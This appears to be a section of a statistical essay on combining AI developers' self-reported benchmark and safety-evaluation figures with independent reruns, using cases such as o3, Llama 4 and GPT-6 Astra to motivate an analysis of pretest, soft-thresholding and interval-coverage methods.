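OpenAI announced its o3 result on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in December 2024. Epoch, which created the benchmark, tested the released model the following April. The two results differ by about four standard errors, with 180 problems in one evaluation and 290 in the other, so sampling error cannot explain the difference. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* describes the announced figure as a probable upper bound from a version with more computing power, and notes that OpenAI had also given a lower bound in line with Epoch's result.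 Candid.Technology's *OpenAI’s o3 model scores lower than initially promised* quotes an OpenAI employee as saying the company had optimised the released model for cost and usefulness. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* adds that OpenAI may have used a more powerful scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps) and a different subset of the problems. Nobody has published how much each factor contributed.

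The ARC-AGI-1 results for o3 isolate some of these causes, because the same independent organisation tested both the preview and the released model on the same semi-private puzzles. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) gives 76% and 88% for the preview at two levels of computing power, and 41% and 53% for the released model at low and medium reasoning effort. OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model with less computing power available, and said that the preview's training data had included 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset. If θ is the released model's rate, an accurate result from a preview can therefore have a large Δ even when an outsider produced it.

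Meta's Llama 4 launch in April 2025 is a similar case. LMArena ranks chat models by asking users which of two answers they prefer. Meta's announcement, reproduced in Willison's *Llama 4*, attributed the model's high score there to an "experimental chat version". The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the standard version later ranked 32nd, though ranks exaggerate the gap because score differences between models are often marginal. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental model was customised to appeal to human voters. It published more than 2,000 of the comparisons and, in a statement that Willison (2025) reposted, promised to update its policies. In Epoch's table, the same model family has a gap of only 2.8 points on GPQA, so one developer's bias can evidently differ a great deal between tests.

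Developers' figures and independent reruns differ widely on agentic tests, even when both use the same model, because scores depend heavily on the scaffold. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* found that changing the scaffold alone moved scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix, by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. The GPT-5.1 figures in the table come from a blog post, gu-log's *Epoch AI Re-Ran SWE-bench Verified* (2026), which attributes the whole gap to the scaffold. Epoch's experiments make that explanation plausible but do not prove it.

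The evidence on 2026 models consists mainly of individual cases, of which GPT-6 Astra is the clearest. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that ARC Prize measured 99.9% with an especially powerful harness (the software around the model), almost the same as OpenAI's figure, and 63% with the benchmark's standard harness. Because ARC Prize published both results, readers can attribute the 37-point gap to the harness.

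Forlini also compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch page and found that Astra's reported hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2% within about a day. OpenAI said that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points, depending on the exact checkpoint, scaffold and run. Noise of that size is minor for a score near 85%, but it can double or halve a failure rate near 4%. Two Stanford researchers told Forlini that the technical documentation did not give the number of test items, which an outsider needs to calculate σ_D.

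### When the rerun is the inaccurate one

A gap between the two figures can come from a mistake on either side. When Artificial Analysis first tested Llama 4, it rejected multiple-choice answers in the form "The best answer is A". The Decoder reports that after Artificial Analysis accepted them, the smaller Llama 4 model's score on its combined index rose from 36 to 43. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that models performed significantly better after Epoch upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits for the benchmark in February 2026. Any gap calculated from the older runs would have overstated the developers' bias.

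The choice of hosting company can also lower a model's score. Epoch ran several open models through different hosts and found that some hosts returned errors, cut answers short or ignored the requested reasoning level. These problems affected newer models more, which are the models evaluators most want to test quickly.

The choice of evaluation program can also produce a large gap. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) cites a case in which the same model, LLaMA-65B, scored 63.7% and 48.8% on the same general-knowledge test under two evaluation programs. The programs worded the prompts and extracted the answers differently.

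If an evaluator's setup misses some harmful answers, the estimate of Δ will include that error, and the independent-only interval will also lose its coverage guarantee.

### Choosing the best of several results

Publishing only the best of several sound runs biases a figure by an amount that depends on the number of runs. Suppose k results have the same true mean μ and independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ. The chance that all k errors are below x standard deviations is Φ(x)^k, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Differentiating gives the density of the largest error, and averaging over that density gives

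expected best result = μ + e_k σ, with e_k = ∫ x · kφ(x)Φ(x)^(k−1) dx,

where φ is the normal density. For a harmful-answer rate, the best result is the lowest, so the bias is −e_k σ.

The table applies this to two cases. The first is the invented developer's test, which uses 4,000 fresh requests each time and has a standard error of 0.43 points. The second is a single run through 198 fixed questions at 85% accuracy. If half of the variance lies between questions, scores on repeated runs have a standard deviation of about 1.8 points.

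| Results to choose from | e_k | Bias with 4,000 requests | Bias with 198 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.24 points | 1.0 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.50 points | 2.1 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.66 points | 2.8 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 0.86 points | 3.6 points |

The bias grows slowly with k and shrinks as each run gets larger. Choosing the best of ten 400-request batches would be enough to produce a 2-point gap, but choosing among complete 4,000-request tests could not realistically do so, because it would take hundreds of thousands of them. On a short benchmark like GPQA Diamond, picking the better of two runs would produce a bias close to the average gap in Epoch's table, though there is no evidence that developers did this.

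Developers can also choose among variants of a model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) used a sample of LMArena's comparisons to count private variants, which companies could test without having to release them or reveal whose they were. It found 27 from Meta shortly before the Llama 4 launch and 10 from Google. Including a separate image leaderboard raises Meta's total to 43.

Variants differ in true quality as well as luck, so the best score partly reflects a better model. If true quality varies between variants with standard deviation τ, the expected best score exceeds the average variant by e_k √(τ² + σ²). A fraction σ²/(τ² + σ²) of that advantage is luck and will disappear in a rerun. With 27 variants and both standard deviations at 1.8 points, the best score is about 5.1 points above average, and half of that is luck. A developer that releases the winning variant and reports its score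 overstates its quality by about 2.5 points. A developer that reports the best score but releases an average variant overstates its quality by the full 5.1 points.

Developers can also select scores by a stated rule. According to Forlini, OpenAI's Astra page discloses that its scores are "the maximum at any effort", so each figure describes the most favourable reasoning level, which may not be the one readers will use. At one point the page showed a cybersecurity score of 11.5% instead of 5.5% for an earlier model, and OpenAI said the higher figure came from a reasoning level that customers could not buy.

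### Missing settings and missing runs

Developers seldom publish the settings that would let outsiders trace the causes of many of these gaps. In Reuel and colleagues' collection, 95.6% of results were reported without the maximum answer length and 93.9% without the temperature. No result on an agentic benchmark included the evaluation plan or the limits on the run, although agentic tests depend most on such choices.

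In the same collection, 181 groups of results had several organisations reporting the same metric, and scores were more than 5% apart in 51.9% of them. Across all pairs of model and benchmark with more than one reporting party, the share was only 7.2%, so the figure depends heavily on which results count as comparable. The 5% threshold also does not account for sampling error. Two unbiased reports with independent standard errors of 2.5 points would differ by more than 5 points about 16% of the time.

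*The novelty exposed* (2026) reviewed 40 technical reports on new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Only eight contained any third-party evaluation. Developers reran the competing models under one setup in eight reports, and copied at least some of the competitors' scores from other reports in 22.

Failed runs are even harder to trace. Masters and colleagues examined 50 popular software repositories for training and testing models, and none reported the number of failed or skipped runs next to the main score. Most often, the software dropped failures without showing a count. OpenAI did disclose that it tested o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified because of infrastructure trouble. A model that solved 70% of those 477 problems and none of the other 23 would score 66.8% on the full set.

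When ARC Prize tested o3 at high reasoning effort, the model returned answers for only 37 of 100 ARC-AGI-1 tasks, and 82% of those answers were correct. Counting the other 63 tasks as failures would lower its accuracy to about 30%. ARC Prize kept the result off its leaderboard because o3 had answered too few tasks. It also noted that accuracy was higher on the first tasks to finish than on later ones, so the 37 were probably not a random subset.

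In the invented example, suppose the developer attempted 4,200 runs and 200 timed out. If half of those would have ended in a harmful answer, the rate would be 420 in 4,200, or 10% instead of 8%. A reader who knew how many runs were missing, but not how they would have ended, could still calculate that the rate for all 4,200 was between 7.6% and 12.4%. Without that number, the reader cannot calculate these limits and must use other evidence to assume a bound on the bias.

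## Testing for agreement before pooling

Averaging helps only if the developer's bias is small. A common compromise is therefore to test whether the two estimates differ significantly (the pretest) and to average them only if they don't. Statisticians call this a pretest or test-and-pool estimator.

### The pretest step by step

The analyst subtracts the evaluator's estimate from the developer's and divides the gap by its standard deviation:

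T = (d − a) / √V, where V = σ_A² + σ_D².

If there is no bias, T follows the standard normal distribution. If |T| is at most a critical value c, the analyst uses the precision-weighted average as the estimate. If |T| is larger, the analyst sets aside the developer's result and uses only a. With c = 1.96, the test rejects in 5% of studies when there is no bias.

In the example, T is −2/1.56 = −1.28. This is within ±1.96, so the results are combined under a 5% test and the estimate is 8.15%. Averaging beats the independent sample when the bias is below one standard deviation of the gap, so an analyst might instead set c = 1 and combine only if the observed gap is also below one standard deviation. Here the observed gap is larger than that, so the estimate is 10%. A test at the 25% level, where c is 1.15, also gives 10%.

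These choices put the estimate on opposite sides of the 9% limit, so the parties should agree on c before anyone sees the data. Lin and colleagues treat the significance level as a tuning parameter that trades bias against variance. They use 5% by convention and note that the best level depends on the unknown bias.

The estimate also jumps at the critical value. Suppose the evaluator had found 44 harmful answers in 400 runs instead of 40. The two samples would still pass the 5% test, and the combined estimate would be 8.2%. With 45, they would fail the test and the estimate would be 11.25%, so a change in one answer out of 4,400 would move the estimate by about 3 percentage points.

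Bancroft published the first formal analysis of such a procedure in 1944, for pooling two variance estimates after testing whether the variances were equal. Mosteller studied pooling based on a t-test in 1948. Paull (1950), in *On a Preliminary Test for Pooling Mean Squares*, found that preliminary tests at the 5% or 25% level often led to incorrect inferences in the final test. He proposed pooling two variance estimates only if their ratio was less than twice the median it would have if the variances were equal. *Estimation of variance after a preliminary test of homogeneity* later gave 1 as the best critical value for that ratio when the variances can differ in only one direction. Both results concern variances, so they don't carry over directly to rates, but they too are stricter than a routine 5% test.

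### Gao and Yang's general form

Gao and Yang extend the method to any quantity that solves an estimating equation, which is an equation that balances on average at the true value. For a rate, the equation states that the results minus the rate average to zero. The evaluator's equation weights each run by one over its chance of inclusion, and the developer's equation uses the doubly robust adjustment. The test-and-pool estimator is the value of θ that solves

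evaluator's equation + I × Λ × developer's equation = 0.

The indicator I is 1 if the pretest passes, which includes the developer's data, and 0 if it rejects, which excludes them. The borrowing weight Λ sets how much those data count when included. With a single rate and no adjustment, the estimate after a pass solves (a − θ) + Λ(d − θ) = 0, so it equals (a + Λd)/(1 + Λ). In the example, the estimate is 10% for Λ = 0 and 9% for Λ = 1. Setting Λ to the variance ratio r, 12.2, gives the precision-weighted estimate of 8.15%.

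To test for agreement, Gao and Yang insert the evaluator's estimate into the developer's equation, which should nearly balance if the developer's procedure is unbiased. They square the remainder and divide by the remainder's variance. With no bias, the result follows a chi-square distribution, the distribution of a sum of squared standard normal variables. For one rate, the statistic is T², here 1.64, and the 5% critical value is 3.84. The test can also cover several rates at once, with one degree of freedom per rate, so an analyst could test the rates on long and short requests together and detect biases that cancel in the total.

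Gao and Yang show how to choose Λ and c from the data. They derive the estimator's mean squared error as a function of Λ, c and the bias, plug in an estimate of the bias based on the gap, and search numerically for the pair with the lowest error.

For a single rate, this search has a surprising answer. If the observed gap stands in for the bias, the estimated error is lowest when c is infinite, so that the test never rejects, and the developer's weight is

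σ_A² / ((d − a)² + σ_A² + σ_D²).

When the gap is large and the analysis treats the bias as known, giving the developer's result a smaller weight always works better than discarding it. In the example, the weight is 0.35 and the estimate is 9.30%. Oberst and colleagues propose the same formula as a simple reference method. It replaces the unknown bias in the optimal weight with the observed gap. The weight falls smoothly as the gap grows, so the estimate does not jump. The formula's weakness is that a noisy gap is a poor guide to the true bias.

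### Why a pass is weak evidence

At the break-even bias of 1.56 points, T has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, so the chance that it falls outside ±1.96 is

1 − Φ(0.96) + Φ(−2.96) = 17%.

The 5% test therefore admits a break-even bias in 83% of studies.

| Reporting bias, in either direction | Rejected with c = 1.96 | Rejected with c = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 32% |
| 1 point | 10% | 41% |
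| 1.56 points | 17% | 52% |
| 2 points | 25% | 62% |
| 3 points | 49% | 82% |
| 4 points | 73% | 94% |

The test at the 5% level has at least an 80% chance of detecting a bias only if the bias is 4.4 points or more. More developer runs hardly help, because the evaluator's standard error of 1.5 points accounts for most of the noise in the gap between the two estimates.

A larger independent sample makes the test more sensitive, but it also lowers the bias that the analyst needs to detect. The break-even bias is one standard deviation of the gap at every sample size, so the 5% test detects it 17% of the time. The evaluator would need about 7,100 runs to have an 80% chance of detecting a fixed bias of 1.56 points, but with that many runs the break-even bias would be only 0.56 points.

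A pass is also almost as likely with a harmful bias as with none. The chance of a pass is 95% with no bias and 83% with a bias at the break-even point, a likelihood ratio of only 1.14. If these two cases were equally likely beforehand, a pass raises the probability of no bias from 50% to 53%.

Gao and Yang study biases that shrink at the same rate as the sampling error as the samples grow, because the difficult biases in real, finite samples are about the same size as the noise. If the bias were fixed instead, a large enough sample would make rejection almost certain, and in theory the test would never miss the bias.

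### Requiring proof of closeness

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The analyst chooses a margin m, the largest acceptable bias, and assumes that the bias is at least that large unless the data show otherwise. At the 5% level, the test passes only if

|d − a| + 1.645√V < m,

which means that the 90% interval for the bias lies wholly between −m and +m. In the example, the left side is 2 + 2.57 = 4.57 points, so the test cannot establish that the bias is smaller than about 4.6 points. Even a gap of exactly zero would leave biases of up to 2.6 points possible.

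The margin must be at least 1.645 + 1.28 = 2.93 standard deviations of the gap to give an 80% chance of passing when the true bias is zero. The requirements below are for 4,000 developer runs and an independent sample whose rate is near 10%.

| Margin | Evaluator's runs needed | Independent-only interval with that many runs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 1,040 | ±1.8 points |
| 2 points | 3,180 | ±1.0 points |
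| 1.56 points | 8,980 | ±0.6 points |
| 1 point | impossible | |

No independent sample is large enough to show agreement within a margin of 1 point, because the developer's result is too noisy. Even if the evaluator knew the true rate exactly, the developer would need at least 6,300 runs. For a margin of 1.56 points, the evaluator would need more than twice as many runs as the developer has, and would then have little reason to borrow the developer's data.

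The analyst also cannot set the margin at the break-even bias, because that bias is only one standard deviation of the gap. Even if the two estimates are identical, the test cannot establish agreement unless the margin exceeds 1.645 standard deviations. The margin has to be based on the decision at hand, for instance on how large an error in the rate would change the release decision.

Reusing the developer's prompts can reduce the sample needed, but the comparison then cannot detect bias from the choice of prompts, which might be the main concern. An equivalence test is therefore a sound way to justify trust in a developer's figure, but it requires a lot of data if the aim is only to decide whether to pool that figure with a small sample.

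### Typical error at each level of bias

The rejection rates do not show how much error the pretest adds or removes. Armstrong, Kline and Sun (2023), in *Adapting to Misspecification*, give a formula that covers all the estimators considered so far. Each starts from the precision-weighted average and subtracts an estimate of the bias that the average contains:

estimate = average − w√V × δ(T),

where w = r/(1 + r) is the developer's usual weight. The methods differ only in the function δ, their estimate of the bias in units of √V. Always averaging means δ = 0, and always using the independent sample means δ = T. The pretest uses 0 if |T| is at most c and T otherwise.

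The average and T are statistically independent, so the errors from the two parts add up without a cross term. With t = Δ/√V for the true bias in the same units,

mean squared error = σ_A² × [1/(1 + r) + R × r/(1 + r)], where R = E[(δ(T) − t)²].

The first term is the variance of the average, and R measures how badly the method estimates the bias. R is t² for the average and 1 for the independent sample, so the two break even at t = 1. For the pretest,

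R = 1 + (t² − 1)P + (c − t)φ(c − t) + (c + t)φ(c + t),

where P = Φ(c − t) − Φ(−c − t) is the chance of a pass. The table gives the typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) in points.

| Reporting bias | Independent sample | Weighted average | Pretest, c = 1.96 | Pretest, c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 0.41 | 0.87 | 1.36 |
| 0.5 points | 1.50 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 1.39 |
| 1 point | 1.50 | 1.01 | 1.29 | 1.47 |
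| 1.56 points | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.67 | 1.57 |
| 2 points | 1.50 | 1.89 | 1.93 | 1.63 |
| 3 points | 1.50 | 2.80 | 2.27 | 1.67 |
| 4 points | 1.50 | 3.72 | 2.24 | 1.60 |
| 6 points | 1.50 | 5.56 | 1.68 | 1.51 |
| 8 points | 1.50 | 7.41 | 1.51 | 1.50 |

As the bias grows, the pretest's error rises and then falls. It peaks at 2.30 points when the bias is about 3.4 points, where the mean squared error is 135% above that of the independent sample. Biases of this size are large enough to add error but small enough to be hard to detect. Very large biases do little harm because the test nearly always catches them. Oberst and colleagues saw the same pattern in simulations and gave the same explanation.

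When there is no bias, the 5% test rejects in only one study in 20, but it still more than doubles the error of the average, from 0.41 to 0.87 points. The test rejects when the two results differ by more than 3.1 points. Without bias, a gap that large usually means that the evaluator's small sample is far from the truth, and the pretest then relies on that sample alone.

Always averaging has a lower error than the 5% pretest when the bias is below 2.1 points, and never averaging has a lower error when the bias is above 1.3 points. At least one of these policies is therefore better than the pretest at every level of bias, and both are better between 1.3 and 2.1 points. The pretest is still a reasonable hedge for an analyst who doesn't know the bias, because it avoids the average's error, which grows without limit as the bias grows, but other hedges add less error.

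### Soft thresholding

The soft-thresholding estimator removes the jump. It follows the weighted average while |T| is at most a threshold λ. Beyond that, it stops moving towards the developer's result but does not return to the evaluator's. In terms of the gap, it is

- a + w(d − a), if |d − a| is at most λ√V;
- a + wλ√V, if d is further above a than that;
- a − wλ√V, if d is further below a than that.

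The developer's result can therefore pull the estimate at most wλ√V away from a. In the formula of Armstrong and colleagues, δ is 0 up to the threshold and then T moved λ units towards zero. When r/(1 + r) is between 0.002 and 0.99, they approximate the best threshold as

λ = 0.45 + 0.24 × ln(1 + r).

They define the "best" threshold as the one that minimises the largest percentage by which the estimator's mean squared error exceeds that of an imaginary analyst who knows a limit on the size of the bias. In the example, λ is 1.07, the largest possible pull is 1.54 points, and the estimate is 8.46%. The estimate would have been 9.4% if the evaluator had found 44 harmful answers and 9.6% with 45, so it avoids the pretest's 3-point jump.

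The idea goes back to Bickel's work in the 1980s. *Parametric Robustness* (Bickel, 1984) derived estimators that do well when a restrictive assumption holds and lose a little robustness when it fails. Armstrong and colleagues report that he found soft thresholding nearly optimal when the bias is either zero or unrestricted. In a 1983 paper that Lin and colleagues cite, Bickel also showed that the mean squared error of soft thresholding rises steadily with the size of the bias and levels off at the value given by R = 1 + λ².

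The largest value of R for a 5% pretest is 2.46, so by that limit soft thresholding has the lower worst case only if λ is below about 1.21. With Armstrong and colleagues' formula for λ, this means a variance ratio below about 23. Of their two applications, on newspapers and voter turnout and on schooling and earnings, one has a ratio below 23 and the other has a ratio above it. The table gives the largest percentage by which each method's mean squared error can exceed that of the unbiased estimate alone.

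| Case | Variance ratio r | Threshold λ | Soft thresholding | 5% pretest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newspapers and turnout | 1.4 | 0.64 | 25% | 87% |
| Invented example | 12.2 | 1.07 | 106% | 135% |
| Schooling and earnings | about 2,500 | 2.07 | 427% | 147% |

Armstrong and colleagues' text gives 75% for the pretest in the newspaper study, but the formula supports the 87% in their table. In the schooling study, the possibly biased estimate is so precise that discarding it would greatly increase the error if it were unbiased. Minimising the largest percentage by which the error exceeds the imaginary analyst's therefore leads to a high threshold, which allows a large error if the bias is large. A developer with millions of runs would create the same situation.

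At Lin and colleagues' default 5% level, soft thresholding has a higher worst-case risk than the pretest, although they recommend it partly because they say its worst-case risk is lower. With λ = 1.96, R can reach 4.84 whatever the variance ratio, which is almost twice the pretest's maximum. In the example, soft thresholding at 1.96 has a lower error than the 5% pretest for biases below about 2.6 points and a higher error beyond that. The advantage that Armstrong and colleagues report in the newspaper study depends on a much lower threshold.

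When r is large, Armstrong and colleagues suggest limiting the worst-case mean squared error directly, say to 50% above that of the unbiased estimate. In the example, this limit requires λ = 0.74. The last column of the table below gives the largest bias at which each method still beats the independent sample.

| Method | Estimate | Typical error with no bias | Largest typical error | Beats the independent sample up to |
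|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sample | 10% | 1.50 | 1.50 | |
| Weighted average | 8.15% | 0.41 | no limit | 1.6 points |
| Pretest, c = 1.96 | 8.15% | 0.87 | 2.30 | 1.3 points |
| Pretest, c = 1 | 10% | 1.36 | 1.67 | 1.2 points |
| Soft thresholding, λ = 1.96 | 8.15% | 0.44 | 3.20 | 1.6 points |
| Soft thresholding, λ = 1.07 | 8.46% | 0.66 | 2.15 | 2.0 points |
| Soft thresholding, λ = 0.74 | 8.94% | 0.85 | 1.84 | 2.2 points |
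| Weight based on the observed gap | 9.30% | 1.07 | 1.67 | 2.3 points |

Soft thresholding with λ = 1.07 improves on the 5% pretest in all three respects, and its error is higher only if the bias exceeds about 4.5 points. With c = 1, the weight based on the observed gap similarly improves on the pretest. This weight also tolerated more bias than the competing methods in every setting that Oberst and colleagues simulated, although no method was best both at zero bias and in the worst case.

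An evaluator who considers large biases plausible should prefer the methods near the bottom of the table, while one who has good reason to trust the developer's procedure can use a higher threshold. In this example, that judgement can change whether the estimate falls above or below the 9% release limit, because the estimates range from 8.15% to 10%.

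## Why the usual interval fails after the test

The naive interval after a pretest is the ordinary 95% interval for whichever estimate the test selected. In the example, the 5% test passes, so the naive interval is centered on the average and runs from 7.34% to 8.96%, and the model meets the 9% rule. This interval would have 95% coverage if the analyst had planned to average from the start and the reporting bias were zero. With a pretest and an unknown bias, its coverage can be as low as 19%.

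### Coverage in two branches

The naive interval contains the true rate if the test passes and the narrow interval around the average contains it, or if the test rejects and the wider independent-only interval contains it. Its coverage is the sum of the probabilities of these two events.

Lin and colleagues derive the sum for an interval that has the same width in both branches. The naive interval has a half-width of 1.96σ_A/√(1 + r) after a pass and 1.96σ_A after a rejection, so each part of their formula needs its own width. As before, t = Δ/√V is the bias in standard deviations of the gap, and P is the chance of a pass. The formula is then

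coverage = P × [Φ(1.96 − t√r) − Φ(−1.96 − t√r)] + ∫ [Φ(1.96√(1 + r) + u√r) − Φ(−1.96√(1 + r) + u√r)] φ(u) du,

where u is the sampling error in T, and the integral covers the values of u for which the test rejects, |t + u| > c.

The first term is a product because the average and T are independent. The second is an integral because the evaluator's estimate a affects both the interval and the test.

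For a bias of 1 point, t is 0.64 and the test passes in 90.2% of studies. The average is then off by 0.92 points, or 2.24 of its standard errors, so its interval contains the true rate 38.9% of the time. The product of these two percentages is 35.1%, and the integral adds 6.9%, for a total coverage of 42.0%. The table gives the same calculation for other biases, with the standard errors fixed at 1.5 and 0.43 points and c = 1.96. The last column is the sum of the two before it, apart from rounding.

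| Reporting bias, in either direction | Test passes | Passes and covers | Rejects and covers | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.0% | 90.3% | 1.3% | 91.5% |
| 0.5 points | 93.8% | 74.9% | 2.8% | 77.7% |
| 1 point | 90.2% | 35.1% | 6.9% | 42.0% |
| 1.65 points | 81.5% | 3.3% | 15.8% | 19.2% |
| 2 points | 75.1% | 0.4% | 22.4% | 22.8% |
| 3 points | 51.5% | 0.0% | 46.0% | 46.0% |
| 5 points | 10.7% | 0.0% | 86.8% | 86.8% |
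| 8 points | 0.1% | 0.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |

Coverage is lowest at a bias of about 1.65 points. This is only 1.06 standard deviations of the gap, so the test usually misses it. But the average has a much smaller standard error, and the part of the bias that enters the average is 3.7 of those standard errors, more than the narrow interval allows for. The number of standard errors is √r times the number of standard deviations, here 3.5 times, so the problem gets worse as the developer's result gets more precise. With 40,000 developer runs instead of 4,000, the lowest coverage is about 4%, at a bias of only 0.6 points.

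A stricter test helps, but not enough. The lowest coverage is about 50% with c = 1 and under 3% with a more lenient test, c = 3.

The estimate itself is much better than these figures suggest. At the break-even bias of 1.56 points, its typical error is only about a tenth larger than the independent sample's. But after a pass, the analyst reports a margin of 0.81 points, and the interval contains the true value only about 20% of the time.

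The direction of the error also matters for the release decision. Suppose the true rate is exactly 9%, so the model should fail, but the developer's procedure understates the rate by 1 percentage point. The naive interval then lies wholly below 9% in about 55% of studies, compared with 2.5% for a valid 95% interval with equal error on each side.

Coverage falls short by less when there is no bias, but it is still 91.5% instead of 95%. The independent-only interval is valid over all studies, but the analyst reports it only when the test rejects. Without bias, the test rejects mostly in studies where the independent sample's estimate is far from the true rate by chance. The interval contains the true rate in only 26% of the studies in which the test rejects. It would contain the true rate in 98.7% of the studies that pass, but for those the analyst reports the interval from the combined data.

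### The shape of the estimate's distribution

The ordinary interval assumes that the estimate follows a normal curve centred on the true rate. After a pretest it doesn't. Lin and colleagues write the error of the pretest estimate in terms of two independent standard normal variables, Z₁ and Z₂. In the notation used here, it is

- σ_A Z₁/√(1 + r) + wΔ, if the test passes;
- σ_A Z₁/√(1 + r) − w√V Z₂, if the test rejects.

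Z₂ is the sampling error in T, so the test rejects when |t + Z₂| > c. In the second case, Z₂ can therefore take only values that lead to a rejection. Its distribution is a truncated normal, a normal curve with the middle cut out.

Suppose the developer's procedure understates the rate by 2 points. In the 75% of studies that pass the test, the estimates cluster about 1.8 points below the true rate. In the 25% where the test rejects, they average about 1.8 points above it, because the test tends to reject when the evaluator's estimate happens to be high. The distribution therefore has two humps, one on each side of the true rate, with few estimates near the true rate itself, and no single standard error can describe that shape.

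Gao and Yang prove a more general version for several rates at once and for any borrowing weight. In their Theorem 1, the large-sample distribution of the test-and-pool estimator is a mixture of two distributions, each the sum of a normal part and a truncated normal part. With precision weights, the truncated part cancels after a pass, which leaves the simpler form above. The mixing proportion is the chance of a pass. Their preprint gives this chance as γ when there is no bias, but defines the cut-off as the (1 − γ) critical value of a chi-square distribution. On the usual reading of that definition, the chance is 1 − γ, or 95% for a 5% test, so the printed γ appears to be a slip.

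The mixing proportion, the positions of the humps and the truncation points all depend on the bias Δ. An analyst who knew Δ could calculate the distribution and read an exact interval from it, or simply subtract the bias. But the data provide only the observed gap, which in the example is compatible with any bias from −5.1 to +1.1 points. Over that range, the naive interval's coverage ranges from 19% to more than 90%.

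### Biases that shrink as the samples grow

With enough data, the test almost always detects a fixed bias, so coverage approaches 95%. But this large-sample result gives little information about coverage at any particular sample size.

Coverage in the table depends on the bias only through its size relative to the standard errors. Quadrupling both samples halves both standard errors, so a 1-point bias would then affect coverage as much as a 2-point bias does at the current sample sizes.

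| Evaluator's runs | Developer's runs | Coverage with a 1-point bias | Bias with the lowest coverage | Lowest coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 4,000 | 42% | 1.65 points | 19% |
| 1,600 | 16,000 | 23% | 0.83 points | 19% |
| 3,600 | 36,000 | 46% | 0.55 points | 19% |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 87% | 0.33 points | 19% |
| 25,600 | 256,000 | 95% | 0.21 points | 19% |

With a fixed 1-point bias, coverage first falls as the sample grows, then recovers only at sample sizes where the evaluator hardly needs the developer's data. The lowest coverage across all possible biases never improves, but occurs at a smaller bias as the sample grows. Coverage therefore converges at each fixed bias but not uniformly over all biases. A guarantee for a study of a given size needs uniform convergence because the bias is unknown.

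Gao and Yang study biases that shrink as the samples grow, called local alternatives, which keep the difficult cases in the analysis. Under a local alternative, t stays the same as the samples grow, so the chance of a pass approaches a value between 0 and 1 and the distribution remains two-humped. The shrinking bias is only a mathematical device, since no one supposes that a developer's real bias shrinks when the developer runs more tests.

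Raising the critical value slowly as the samples grow does not solve the problem. The test would eventually almost always pass when there is no bias and almost always reject a fixed bias, a property statisticians call consistent selection. But Leeb and Pötscher (2005), in *Model Selection and Inference*, call it a myth that consistent selection leaves later inference unaffected in large samples. As the figures for c = 3 show, a higher critical value lets larger biases through, and the interval after a pass is as narrow as before.

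### Why the bootstrap does not help

The bootstrap is the standard remedy when an estimator has an awkward distribution. The analyst resamples the observed runs to create many artificial datasets, repeats the whole procedure on each, including the pretest, and takes the interval from the spread of the resulting estimates. This seems to account for the selection step, because every artificial dataset goes through the test.

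The bootstrap's artificial datasets have a bias equal to the observed gap, not to the true bias Δ. In the example the gap is −2 points, so about 75% of them would pass, whatever Δ is. Suppose Δ is at the break-even point, where 83% of real studies pass. T then varies around 1 with a standard deviation of 1, so values from 0 to 2 are common, and between 48% and 95% of the artificial datasets would pass, depending on T. The bootstrap therefore shows how the procedure would behave if the true bias equaled the observed gap, and its interval can be too wide in one study and too narrow in the next. If the bias is local, larger samples do not remove this error.

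Gao and Yang give the formal reason: the ordinary bootstrap requires a regular estimator, one whose limiting distribution does not change with the local bias. They note that a common alternative, drawing artificial datasets smaller than the original, depends critically on choosing the right size for those datasets and can perform poorly in small samples.

A better resampling scheme cannot solve the problem either. *Can One Estimate The Unconditional Distribution of Post-Model-Selection Estimators?* (Leeb and Pötscher, 2007) studies regressions in which the data determine whether some explanatory variables are kept. A consistent estimator of the distribution of the estimates after selection becomes accurate at each fixed parameter value as the sample grows. Leeb and Pötscher proved that, even so, within a range of parameter values that shrinks at the same rate as the sampling error, there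 are always values at which any such estimator is wrong by more than a fixed amount with probability approaching one. The proof covers estimators that use randomisation, which includes every form of resampling. The same limits apply to estimates of the bias and mean squared error after selection.

The theorem covers linear regression with normal errors, and pooling two samples nearly fits that setting. All 4,400 runs can go in one regression, with θ as the coefficient of interest and Δ as the coefficient on an indicator for the developer's runs. The pretest determines whether Δ is set to zero. The harmful-answer data are binary, so the errors are not normal, but this matters little in samples this large.

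The limit still applies when we consider only studies with the same test result. In a companion paper, *Can one estimate the conditional distribution of post-model-selection estimators?*, Leeb and Pötscher reach a similar conclusion for the estimator's distribution given the selected model.

These theorems rule out estimating the estimator's distribution from the data and treating that estimate as reliable. An analyst can still get a valid interval, either by using the independent-only interval, which requires no knowledge of that distribution, or by widening the pretest interval to allow for the least favourable bias.

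### The same failure in other fields

Researchers have found the same drop in coverage in several other kinds of study that test first and pool afterwards. The closest parallel is an experiment in which each person receives two treatments, one after the other. The first period alone gives an unbiased comparison. Adding the second period usually makes the comparison more precise, but the first treatment may still affect people's responses to the second (carryover). For decades analysts tested for a difference in carryover and pooled the periods if they found none. *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) reports that Freeman showed in 1989 that the resulting intervals have low coverage even when there is no such difference, and concluded that the procedure was too misleading to use.

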